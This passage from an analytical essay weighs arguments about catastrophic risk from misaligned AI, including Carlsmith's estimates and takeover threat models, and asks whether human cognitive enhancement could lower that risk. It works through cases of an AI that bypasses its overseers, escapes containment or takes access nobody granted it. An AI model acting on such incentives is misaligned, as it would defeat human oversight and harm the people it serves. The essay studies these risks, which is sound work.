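The total is a product, so doubling any one factor doubles the total. The two factors of 0.40 have the most room to rise, and most of the disagreement is about them. Raising both to 0.95 would give a total of 29 per cent, while lowering one to 0.10 and leaving the other at 0.40 would give 1.3 per cent.

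Carlsmith had reasons for keeping both low. He expected a perfectly safe system to be very hard to build, but thought it might not be very hard to build one that behaved safely in the situations it actually met. Developers could train strongly against any power-seeking they observed, and ordinary testing would reveal many problems. On the fifth premise, he stressed that a trillion dollars of damage is very far from the end of human control. Six Hurricane Katrinas would cost about that much, and he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion.

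In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10 per cent. If the AI of 2026 already shows that the first two premises are true, and the other figures stay the same, the estimate is 9.9 per cent. But the other figures should probably change too. His 0.40 for the third premise took into account that fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment, and much of that time would be lost if advanced AI arrived early.

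Yudkowsky has objected that estimates of this form commit the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the overall estimate. Somebody who never gives a premise more than 90 per cent can reach at most 73 per cent with three premises and 35 per cent with ten.

People also tend to forget how much assuming the earlier premises should change their estimates of the later ones. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of three premises has a probability of 0.8 if it is hard and 0.1 if it is easy. Someone who ignores this connection gives each premise the average probability, 0.45, and calculates the probability that all three are true as 0.45³, or about 9 per cent. The correct probability is the average of 0.8³ and 0.1³, or about 26 per cent, because learning that the first premise is true makes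 it much more likely that alignment is hard, and therefore that the other two are true.

Carlsmith was aware of these problems. He replied that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some events do require many conditions. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admitted that this is weak support, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He agreed that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, and would have added a percentage point or two for that. With his own low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, so the calculation is more useful for showing where people disagree than for settling the disagreement.

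### How close the goals would have to be

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that some small omissions from an AI's goals would destroy nearly everything of value. In his best-known example, which concerns boredom, an AI that shared every human value except the desire for novelty might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. He claimed that more than one kind of error would be this destructive, but not that every error would be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives a similar result when one omitted attribute is essential and the optimiser never stops.

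Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) doubt that training would get an AI even this close. They compare an AI's eventual desires to the human taste for ice cream. Evolution favoured human ancestors who liked energy-rich food, but someone observing them could hardly have predicted that their descendants would want something sweet, fatty and frozen. Similarly, an AI might behave well throughout training because of drives that, once it had the power to choose, it could satisfy most fully in ways that have nothing to do with people.

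In *How Human-Like Do Safe AI Motivations Need to Be?* (2025), Carlsmith disputed the claim that strange motives necessarily lead to disaster. An AI's ideal world might be worthless to people, but its behaviour depends on the options it actually has. An AI with alien motives could still follow instructions and decline to seize power when it had the chance. Anyone arguing that such motives would lead to catastrophe must therefore also show that they would favour a takeover when one was possible.

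Suppose an AI values its ideal world at 100, a world in which it cooperates with people at 60, and a failed takeover at 0. It will cooperate as long as its chance of a successful takeover is below 60 per cent. A superintelligence with a 99 per cent chance would gain 39 in expected value by attempting one, so it would cooperate only if its aversion to seizing power outweighed that gain. Safety would then depend on this one aversion, and the AI could lack many other human values. Giving an AI this aversion requires less than giving it all of human morality, so Carlsmith is right that fragility alone does not establish doom.

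Developers would still have to get the AI's goals right without a realistic test, because they cannot safely give it a real opportunity to take over the world to see what it does. They must rely on its behaviour in safe tests carrying over to the dangerous case. The agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin shows how that can fail. Yudkowsky and Soares think failure is nearly certain with present methods, while Carlsmith considers it a serious but open possibility, but neither side has evidence from a system that actually had the opportunity to take over.

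### Doubts about runaway improvement

Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues against Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Useful ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Sustaining the growth in transistors per chip, for instance, came to require about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress also tends to stall on the slowest part of the process, such as physical experiments, and hardware eventually reaches limits of energy and materials.

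Whether an AI's self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on how fast the work gets harder. Suppose each doubling of its research ability takes λ times as much work as the last. Since the AI works twice as fast after each doubling, the next one takes λ/2 times as long. If λ is 3 and the first doubling takes a year, the next two take 1.5 and 2.25 years, and progress slows down. If λ is 1.5, they take 0.75 and 0.56 years, and without physical limits, any number of doublings would fit into four years.

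The figures for chips do not show which case applies. An eighteenfold increase in work over roughly twenty doublings is only about 15 per cent more per doubling, which on its own would suggest an explosion. But twice as many transistors do not make a computer twice as good at research, and Thorstad points out that performance has often risen only steadily while computing power grew exponentially. He makes a good case against assuming a runaway process. But the danger does not require one, because a system could outperform people at hacking or persuasion after decades of ordinary progress. Carlsmith put less weight on rapid self-improvement than many earlier writers.

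Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, doubts that the current approach will get that far. He has long argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because text does not teach them how the physical world works. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also argued in 2019 that the drive to dominate comes from evolution and does not come with intelligence. They may be right about that drive, but a machine without it could still seek power as a means to some other goal.

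The events of 2026 make the strong claim that language models can only repeat what they have read no longer plausible. AI systems answered mathematical questions that had been open for decades and helped to design new viruses. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses a collection of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October. Hundreds of AI agents planned and carried out a hacking attack over several days. LeCun's narrower point about the physical world is harder to test this way, since mathematics and hacking both take place entirely in symbols.

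### Doubts about takeover

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI will keep improving but distinguish its ability from its power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a technology changes the world only as fast as organisations can adopt it. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. They also argue that nobody would give an AI control of anything important until it had proved reliable in less important work, and that a system that took instructions as literally as the paperclip maximiser would fail long before then. They would rely on familiar protections, such as monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs, rather than on alignment alone.

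They have since clarified the claim's scope. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in late 2025 with researchers who expect much faster change, they agreed that a sufficiently general and capable AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. The two groups still disagreed about whether such an AI was likely to arrive soon.

The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for the argument that people will grant power only to systems that have earned it, because the agents took access that nobody had granted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had isolated the agents badly, that the harm was limited, and that they themselves recommend better security. Their account of slow adoption has held up better, since many of the agents businesses use still do routine office work and make mistakes.

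Other critics complain that nobody explains how software would kill eight billion people. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, says an AI trying to create a deadly virus would be like someone building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. If making a virus were easy, he says, designing drugs would be easy too.

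Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that people already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a cleverer system might trick somebody into doing the work. Soares suggests that it could use an automated laboratory. Both explain how a system without hands could run experiments, but they do not answer Xing's point that real experiments usually fail. A system would need time and many attempts, which would give people more opportunities to notice. Khlaaf's objection is strongest against confident forecasts that give dates. Researchers can test earlier steps, such as whether systems hide their actions or resist shutdown, but nobody can safely test the last step.

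Superintelligence might also add little to the dangers that people already pose. Governments have nuclear weapons, and a terrorist with a capable but obedient AI might do enormous harm. Rogue machines are not experts' main near-term concern either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts chose the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 per cent of lists, followed by the centralisation of power on 23.5 per cent.

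Carlsmith answers that most disasters are passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to outwit the people cleaning it up. A misaligned system might do both, and it could copy itself and survive conditions that would kill its opponents. People would have advantages too, because they built the world's infrastructure for their own use. Human attackers could kill millions, but survivors can usually rebuild. A misaligned superintelligence would have a reason to prevent rebuilding, so the loss would be more likely to be permanent.

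### What AI researchers estimate

The largest recent survey of these opinions is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

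One question was how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in the 2023 survey, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

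The question is broader than this argument because it is not limited to catastrophes caused by badly specified goals. When asked about particular worries for the next thirty years, 46 per cent of the survey's respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals, and 83 per cent about the spread of false information. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. These results are compatible, because somebody can think a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about a problem that already exists.

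Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey's sampling may have biased it towards alarm, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. When nine in ten people do not answer, worried researchers may well be overrepresented. But employees of the leading AI companies, some of whom are very worried, are probably underrepresented, because they publish less at these venues than they used to.

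In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger, still at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Irving put it at about 50 per cent without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. These estimates cover different periods and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless.

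The people who speak publicly are also an unusual group. Palisade Research interviewed twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, including Irving and Nanda, whose estimate was at least 10 per cent. Palisade found them through its contacts and acknowledged that safety researchers were overrepresented. Carlsmith similarly acknowledged that most of his friends and colleagues already worried about AI.

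*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the survey question to 241 models from 33 developers. The models' answers probably reflect the published polls of human experts, so they are not independent evidence.

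## What enhancing people changes in the risk, and what it leaves in place

Enhancing people could make an AI catastrophe less or more likely without any change to an AI system's goals. This is consistent with the independence claim, which is that if people build a separate AI system that pursues goals and is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, they have to get its goals right even if they have enhanced themselves.

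### Where enhancement enters the calculation

A simple calculation separates the ways in which enhancement could matter:

risk = P(people build a superintelligence) × P(it is misaligned, if they build it) × P(they fail to stop it, if it is misaligned)

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Scenario | People build it | It is misaligned | They fail to stop it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
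| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Enhanced people are better at stopping it | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Alignment work succeeds, without enhancement | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| Enhanced people are better at stopping it but build it sooner | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Enhancing people can directly change whether they build a superintelligence and whether they can stop one that goes wrong. But it can lower the chance of misalignment only through alignment work, for example by helping researchers do it better.

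Alignment does better in the table only because the example cuts the chance of misalignment thirtyfold and halves the chance of failing to stop a misaligned system. A thirtyfold cut in the latter would also give 0.004, so the table does not prove that alignment matters more than the ability to stop a bad system. The case for alignment depends on whether oversight could ever improve that much, and there is some reason to doubt it. People would have to contain a misaligned system for as long as it existed. If it had a 1 per cent chance of escaping each year, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of escaping within fifty years. An aligned system would not try to escape, but developers would have to align every new system and keep it aligned whenever they retrained it.

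The last row of the table represents a general danger of enhancement. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for making advanced AI safe, warns that people who are better at solving problems will also find it easier to develop dangerous technologies. In the example, the chance that people build a superintelligence starts at 0.8 and cannot rise much further, so the main harm comes from timing. If enhanced engineers build the system years earlier, alignment researchers have less time, and the chance of misalignment rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Together with the small rise in the chance that people build the system at all, this cancels almost all the benefit of better oversight. Enhanced people might equally decide to wait, and the survey suggests combining cognitive enhancement with moral enhancement to encourage the cooperation that waiting would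 require.

Enhancement and misalignment are therefore not statistically independent, because learning whether people had enhanced themselves would tell you something about the chance of misalignment. The independence claim is that somebody has to do the work of alignment whether or not people are enhanced, though better researchers may make that work easier.

### Earlier hopes of keeping pace

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe enhancement as an attempt to give humans and AI "a level playing field". They write that, in principle, gains in AI's abilities would not be a problem if people could improve themselves to the same level. This is an argument about stopping a misaligned system, and it can succeed only if people keep up with AI.

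The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected enhancement to begin with brain-computer interfaces, continue with microscopic robots inside the brain and end with whole brain emulation. The neuroscientist Randal Koene criticised plans to create safe AI because he considered emulation more feasible and more reliable. If he was right, the claim that alignment is needed with or without enhancement would direct effort to alignment that should go to emulation.

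But several people who took enhancement seriously doubted that it would let humans keep up with AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed brain emulation as a way to keep up, but expected AI to arrive first. He also thought emulated people would be less competitive than AI designed for computers unless they made themselves radically non-human. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, argued that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a combined mind would be insignificant. Kurzweil himself said that connecting brains directly to computers would keep people level with AI for only another couple of decades.

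People may have to choose between keeping their values and competing with AI, although this is speculation and does not rest on measurements of enhanced people. Sotala and Yampolskiy think that somebody who extended their brain with more of the same architecture might stay roughly human and keep their original values, but that connecting it to programs that work very differently could change those values. If those programs were also more powerful, people competing with AI would be under pressure to choose them. Bostrom speculated that people might hand over so many skills to non-conscious modules that they would stop experiencing anything, and that they would then outcompete those who had refused. Humanity's successors could therefore keep pace with AI but lose much of what people wanted to protect, such as their values and conscious experience.

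Sotala and Yampolskiy still listed merging with machines among the most promising options for the medium term. For the long term they favoured AI that learns human values and AI with a human-like architecture, both of which concern the AI's design. They thought proposals to integrate AI into society through laws and markets would work only if AI improved gradually and somebody could reliably build systems with acceptable values, so it was better to concentrate on building safe AI. The level playing field also seems to require gradual progress, since people can't keep up with a system that overtakes them in a week.

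### Better judges at the off switch

Smarter overseers should make fewer mistakes, which in the off-switch game gives a robot that is unsure of its goal more reason to defer to them. In the earlier example, a robot that was 95 per cent confident in its plan acted without permission when the human erred 10 per cent of the time. If enhancement reduces the error rate to 2 per cent, deferring is worth 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, compared with 0.90 for acting, so the same robot defers. The confidence level below which it defers rises from 90 to 98 per cent.

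This is a real benefit, but it depends on earlier alignment work. Somebody had to build a robot designed to do what people want and to allow for errors in its estimate of what they want.

If a robot is certain of a wrong goal, making its human overseers better at recognising harmful plans gives it slightly more reason to bypass them. Suppose it is certain that a harmful plan is worth 1, and values being blocked at 0. If the overseers mistakenly approve the plan 10 per cent of the time, deferring to them is worth 0.10 to the robot. If they improve and err only 2 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 0.02. Acting without permission is worth 1 in both cases, so the robot's gain from bypassing the overseers rises from 0.90 to 0.98.

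The same overseers might also be better at designing locks, spotting deception and noticing when a system has copied itself. That would make them more likely to stop the robot, but it would be behaving well only because it had no opportunity to behave badly.

The extent to which enhancement could reduce the overseers' mistakes depends partly on how complicated a superintelligence's plans would be. David Manheim suggests in *Davidmanheim's Shortform* (2025) that superintelligent reasoning might have a limit to its complexity, as it seems to in chess, where people can watch the program AlphaZero's games and mostly see what it is doing. Or it might have no such limit and become impossible for people to understand. Manheim is unsure whether move 37, a famous surprise by the Go program AlphaGo, is beyond human understanding or just belongs to a new style that players can learn.

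Somewhat cleverer people would understand more of a superintelligence's plans if the complexity of those plans has a limit, as it seems to in chess, but if it has none, a modest improvement in human ability might make no practical difference. Even in chess, people who can follow AlphaZero's moves still lose to it. An overseer would also have to judge a plan before it succeeded, in a domain where it may not be obvious who is winning.

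### Who would be enhanced

If nobody is enhanced, people have to use the abilities they have now to align a superintelligence, contain it or refrain from building it. The same would be true if enhancement arrived after the superintelligence did.

If only a few people are enhanced, their effect on the risk depends heavily on which companies use their work. If ten companies each build one superintelligence, and each system independently has a 30 per cent chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned is about 97 per cent. If nine of the companies hire enhanced researchers who reduce the chance for their own systems to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one system is misaligned is still about 36 per cent, mostly because of the tenth company. If that company used the same methods, the figure would be under 10 per cent. A few enhanced researchers could therefore reduce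 the risk a great deal if every developer adopted their results, but much less if they gave one careful company an advantage. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the nine aligned systems could help contain a misaligned one.

Enhancing everyone would give people their best chance of stopping a misaligned system, because defenders everywhere would be more capable. But it would also make careless developers more capable, along with anyone who might release a dangerous system on purpose, and it would not correct any AI system's goals.

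If universally enhanced people could contain every misaligned system forever, the independence claim would be false in practice, because the systems' goals would no longer matter much. But containment would still make the systems less useful, because their owners could safely use only the results they were able to check. A company that relaxed its checks would get more out of its system than its competitors got from theirs, so companies would constantly be tempted to relax them.

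Some people would decline enhancement, and others would be too young or too poor to have it. Even if enhancement made other people a match for AI, it would do little for this group directly. If a misaligned AI left enhanced people alone only because they could fight back, it would have no such reason to spare the rest, who would depend on enhanced people for protection. An AI aligned with humanity as a whole would protect everyone, enhanced or not, but an AI aligned only with its owners might not. The two halves of the definition of alignment could therefore lead to different outcomes for unenhanced people.

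### OpenAI's proposal for a relative limit

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as developers gained confidence in their safety, security and alignment methods, and also "as human capabilities grow". Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

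OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

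If AI were limited relative to human ability, enhancing people could allow more powerful AI without making it any easier to control. Suppose ability could be measured on a single scale, with people at 1 and AI allowed to be twice as capable, at 2. If enhancement raised people to 2 and the limit stayed where it was, they would have caught up. If the limit rose in proportion, AI could go to 4 and would still be twice as capable as its overseers. OpenAI has not proposed a fixed ratio, so this is a risk in the idea, not a known feature of the policy. It would also matter whose abilities counted, because a limit that followed those of an enhanced few would rise for everyone else as well.

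Perplexity can rank one model against another, but it doesn't measure how far either exceeds people in planning or persuasion, or whether enhancement has narrowed the gap. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's scores, because they come from its internal code.

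OpenAI also warned that people might be unable to control a system "vastly beyond our understanding", however well its developers had aligned it. This makes sense if control requires understanding. A perfectly aligned system would presumably respect people's wish to stay in control, but people could keep the legal power to approve every decision and still be unable to judge any of them, so their approval would be a formality.

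The three-part calculation above omits this danger because it counts only misaligned systems. Suppose 99 per cent of superintelligences would be aligned, but an aligned one still had a 5 per cent chance of permanently ending human control. This would add 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.04, to the risk, which is ten times the 0.004 that remained after successful alignment work. These figures are invented, but they show why alignment can be necessary without being enough. Enhancement could help here in a way that alignment might not, by helping people better understand what they were approving.

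### Reactions to the proposal

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if one broke it. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because OpenAI did name monitorability as a condition for passing the first threshold, but it would be hard to show that a company had broken a limit nobody had set. In a post that NDTV Profit (2026) reproduced, Altman himself called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

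Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for worrying about a technology his company is building. OpenAI answers that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. It says its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at a real competitive disadvantage. This is a reasonable argument for shared rules, but it makes the lack of an enforcer more serious, because companies under competitive pressure are the most likely to break a voluntary agreement.

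Dario Amodei published a rival plan a few hours earlier. According to Diario TI, he wants public agencies or licensed third parties to test models, with the power to block their training or release. He also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to develop its successor. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common metric, but said that self-regulation was not enough. His plan includes an enforcer, which OpenAI's lacks. Slower AI development would also give people more time to work on alignment and enhancement, but two or three months would make little difference to anything that takes years.

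### A world that builds no such AI

The independence claim does not apply if people are enhanced and nobody ever builds a separate, goal-directed superintelligence. People could still use AI tools that did not pursue goals or were too limited to threaten human control. A complete merger between humans and AI would fit this exception only if nobody also built a separate, goal-directed superintelligence.

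Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology's benefits are great.

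A ban would have to work everywhere and keep working. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that one country's refusal to cooperate might lead to catastrophe, and that some writers expected advanced AI to be easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons. They added that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which governments might detect without very elaborate surveillance. Enhancement could make detection harder if cleverer engineers found cheaper ways to build the forbidden system.

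Suppose a ban reduced the chance of anyone building a superintelligence from 0.8 to 0.1 and changed nothing else. The risk would fall from 0.12 to 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015. All of the remaining risk would come from cases where the ban failed, and someone would still need to have worked out how to align the system. People might be better prepared by then if enhanced researchers had spent the years of the ban working on alignment, but worse prepared if everyone had assumed the ban made that work unnecessary, or if the builders were working in secret and could not ask for help.

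## How much human ability can be raised, and how fast

Enhancement can reduce the risk from AI only if it raises human ability enough and in time. Drugs and training work on adults today, but their effects are small. Selecting or editing embryos could do more, but the children would need over twenty years to grow up and train. Whole brain emulation depends on technology that nobody has built. Brain-computer interfaces raise the question of whose goals a system combining a person and a computer would have.

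### Drugs and training

In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (2020), Roberts and colleagues pooled trials of three stimulants. Modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, improved performance by about 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by about 0.21, while d-amphetamine had no clear effect. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so these effects are comparable to about 2 and 3 IQ points. They last only as long as the drug does, and the trials measured skills such as memory and attention, not the ability to do research.

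Brain training has done worse. Owen and colleagues tested it on 11,430 people in *Putting brain training to the test* (2010). After six weeks, the participants were better at the exercises they had practised but not at other tests, even closely related ones. Ordinary education works better. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) found that each extra year raised IQ by roughly 1 to 5 points. But most researchers have already spent about twenty years in education, and another year may add less.

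### The arithmetic of embryo selection

A couple having in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often has several embryos to choose from, and a laboratory can read the DNA of each one. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up thousands of small genetic effects. If the parents implant the embryo with the highest score for intelligence instead of a random one, the expected gain in IQ is

gain = i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

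Here n is the number of embryos, and R² is the share of the population's variation in IQ that the score predicts. The formula halves R² because the embryos are siblings, and only about half of the genetic variation in a population lies within families. The term i(n) is the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

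With ten embryos and an R² of 0.5, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.5, or about 11.5 points. With an R² of 0.05, it is about 3.6.

| R² | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 0.14 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 0.19 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 0.33 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 0.50 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

The gain from embryo selection is proportional to the square root of R², so doubling the gain requires a score that predicts four times as much of the variation. Adding embryos helps even less. Choosing from a thousand would give only about twice the gain of choosing from ten, and a typical IVF cycle produces about five.

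The optimistic estimate comes from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). As Interweave Consulting (2016) explains, they simulated ten million couples and found an average gain of 11.5 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points for the genetic differences between siblings, which is what the formula gives when R² is 0.5.

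Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, tested an existing genetic score, which predicted 4.3 per cent of the variation in IQ, on simulated embryos built from the genomes of real people. Selecting the embryo with the highest score produced an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 with ten. Shulman and Bostrom calculated what selection might achieve with a far better predictor than the one available in 2019, so the two papers do not really disagree about the mathematics.

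An average gain also guarantees little for any one child. Karavani and colleagues considered parents of average IQ who chose among ten embryos using a genetic score that predicted 15 per cent of the variation in IQ. The child's expected IQ was 106, but the 95 per cent prediction interval ran from about 88 to 125, and the chance of an IQ below 100 was about one in four.

### The claims of 2025 and 2026

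Predictors have improved since 2019, at least according to the companies that sell them. In 2025 the startup Herasight offered a predictor that it said was worth 6 to 9 IQ points, as reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, whose author declares a conflict of interest. In September 2026 another startup, Nucleus Genomics, announced that its new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points".

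The 14-point figure overstates the gain from embryo selection. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that it is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who didn't use the test would get an average embryo, so the gain is about 7 points. With five embryos, the gain is about 5 points.

These gains follow from the formula if R² is 0.19, the figure Nucleus reports from tests on about 40,000 siblings, but it is harder to establish whether that figure is right. Nucleus measured IQ with a short reasoning test in the UK Biobank, a large health database, and adjusted the result upwards because short tests are unreliable. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, since a child's ability does not depend on the noise in somebody else's test, but it makes R² depend on an estimate of that noise. If 60 per cent of the variation in test scores reflected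 real differences in ability, the unadjusted R² would be about 0.11 and the gain from ten embryos about 5.5 points.

The geneticist Sasha Gusev independently estimated the limit of embryo selection for IQ in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* (The Infinitesimal). The best polygenic score published at the time predicted 4.9 per cent of the variation in IQ. Gusev calculated that even a perfect score of this type would predict only 14 per cent within families, for a gain of about 6 points from ten embryos. By comparison, a person's IQ score typically changes by 8 points when they retake the test a month later. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* had set the ceiling higher, at about 9 points, using a score that predicts 33 per cent of the variation.

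Nucleus's claim is above Gusev's ceiling but could still be true, because Gusev did not adjust for unreliable tests. If the tests behind the 14 per cent were as noisy as in the example above, the adjusted ceiling would be about 23 per cent and the gain nearly 8 points. A gain of 7 points would then be possible, but only if the score were close to the best anyone could make.

Scores can also be less accurate when used to compare siblings. Many apparent genetic effects really reflect where people live and their social circumstances, according to Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, and siblings mostly share these. Nucleus largely answered this objection by testing its score on siblings, but only for people like those in its sample, who were all of European ancestry.

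A week before Nucleus announced its model, the National Advertising Division, an industry watchdog, recommended that the company stop implying that it could accurately tell which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. If its score explains 19 per cent of the variation between siblings, as Nucleus says, the higher-scoring of two siblings will be the more intelligent only about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Karavani's team also looked at height in real families with about ten children each. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* reports that the child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of these families.

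The American Society for Reproductive Medicine advised doctors in December 2025 not to use polygenic screening clinically yet. Nobody has followed children selected this way to adulthood to see whether the predictions were right. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a 2026 study of scores for breast cancer, notes that researchers have not fully tested the scores in embryos.

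### What a few points could do

A small rise in average ability can greatly increase the number of exceptional people. About 1.3 people in a thousand have an IQ above 145. If the average were 107 instead of 100, with the same spread, about 5.6 in a thousand would, roughly four times as many. This increase matters more for research than the rise in the average does, because research may depend heavily on a small number of unusually able people.

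But few parents could use the technology soon. IVF accounts for 2 to 3 per cent of births in the United States, according to Astral Codex Ten. If all those children gained 7 IQ points, about 8 per cent more people with IQs above 145 would be born there each year. Most parents having IVF don't select for intelligence, though. City News Service's *Super babies?* puts the cost of sequencing, scoring and selection at $50,000 to $200,000, and cites an estimate that only hundreds of genetically screened children existed worldwide by 2025.

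Selection could have a much larger effect if it ran for several generations in a laboratory. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* says this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations. Five rounds at 7 points each would add 35 points, but later rounds would probably add less as the useful variation ran out and the score became less accurate for increasingly unusual genomes.

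MIRI's *New Paper* describes embryo selection as strategically important for work on safe AI. Shulman and Bostrom thought ordinary embryo selection would probably not have drastic effects within fifty years, but that making eggs and sperm from stem cells could allow very large changes. Scientists have bred mice from such eggs and sperm, but work on human eggs is still at an early stage.

### Gene editing

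Gene editing could introduce variants that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls after editing a single gene in their embryos to make them resistant to HIV. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants, nearly all with tiny effects, so a large gain would require many edits to the same embryo.

If each edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 10 points would take 50 successful edits. Polygenic scores often pick out a variant that is merely inherited along with the one that affects intelligence. If half of the edits hit the wrong variant, the embryo would need 100 edits. If each edit also had a 1 per cent chance of causing serious damage, the chance of at least one such error would be about 63 per cent. Better editing tools and better knowledge of which variants affect intelligence would reduce this risk, but people edited as embryos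 would still need years to grow up. Editing the brains of adults would avoid that wait, but the editor would have to reach billions of cells, and it might be too late to change variants that act while the brain is developing.

### Whole brain emulation

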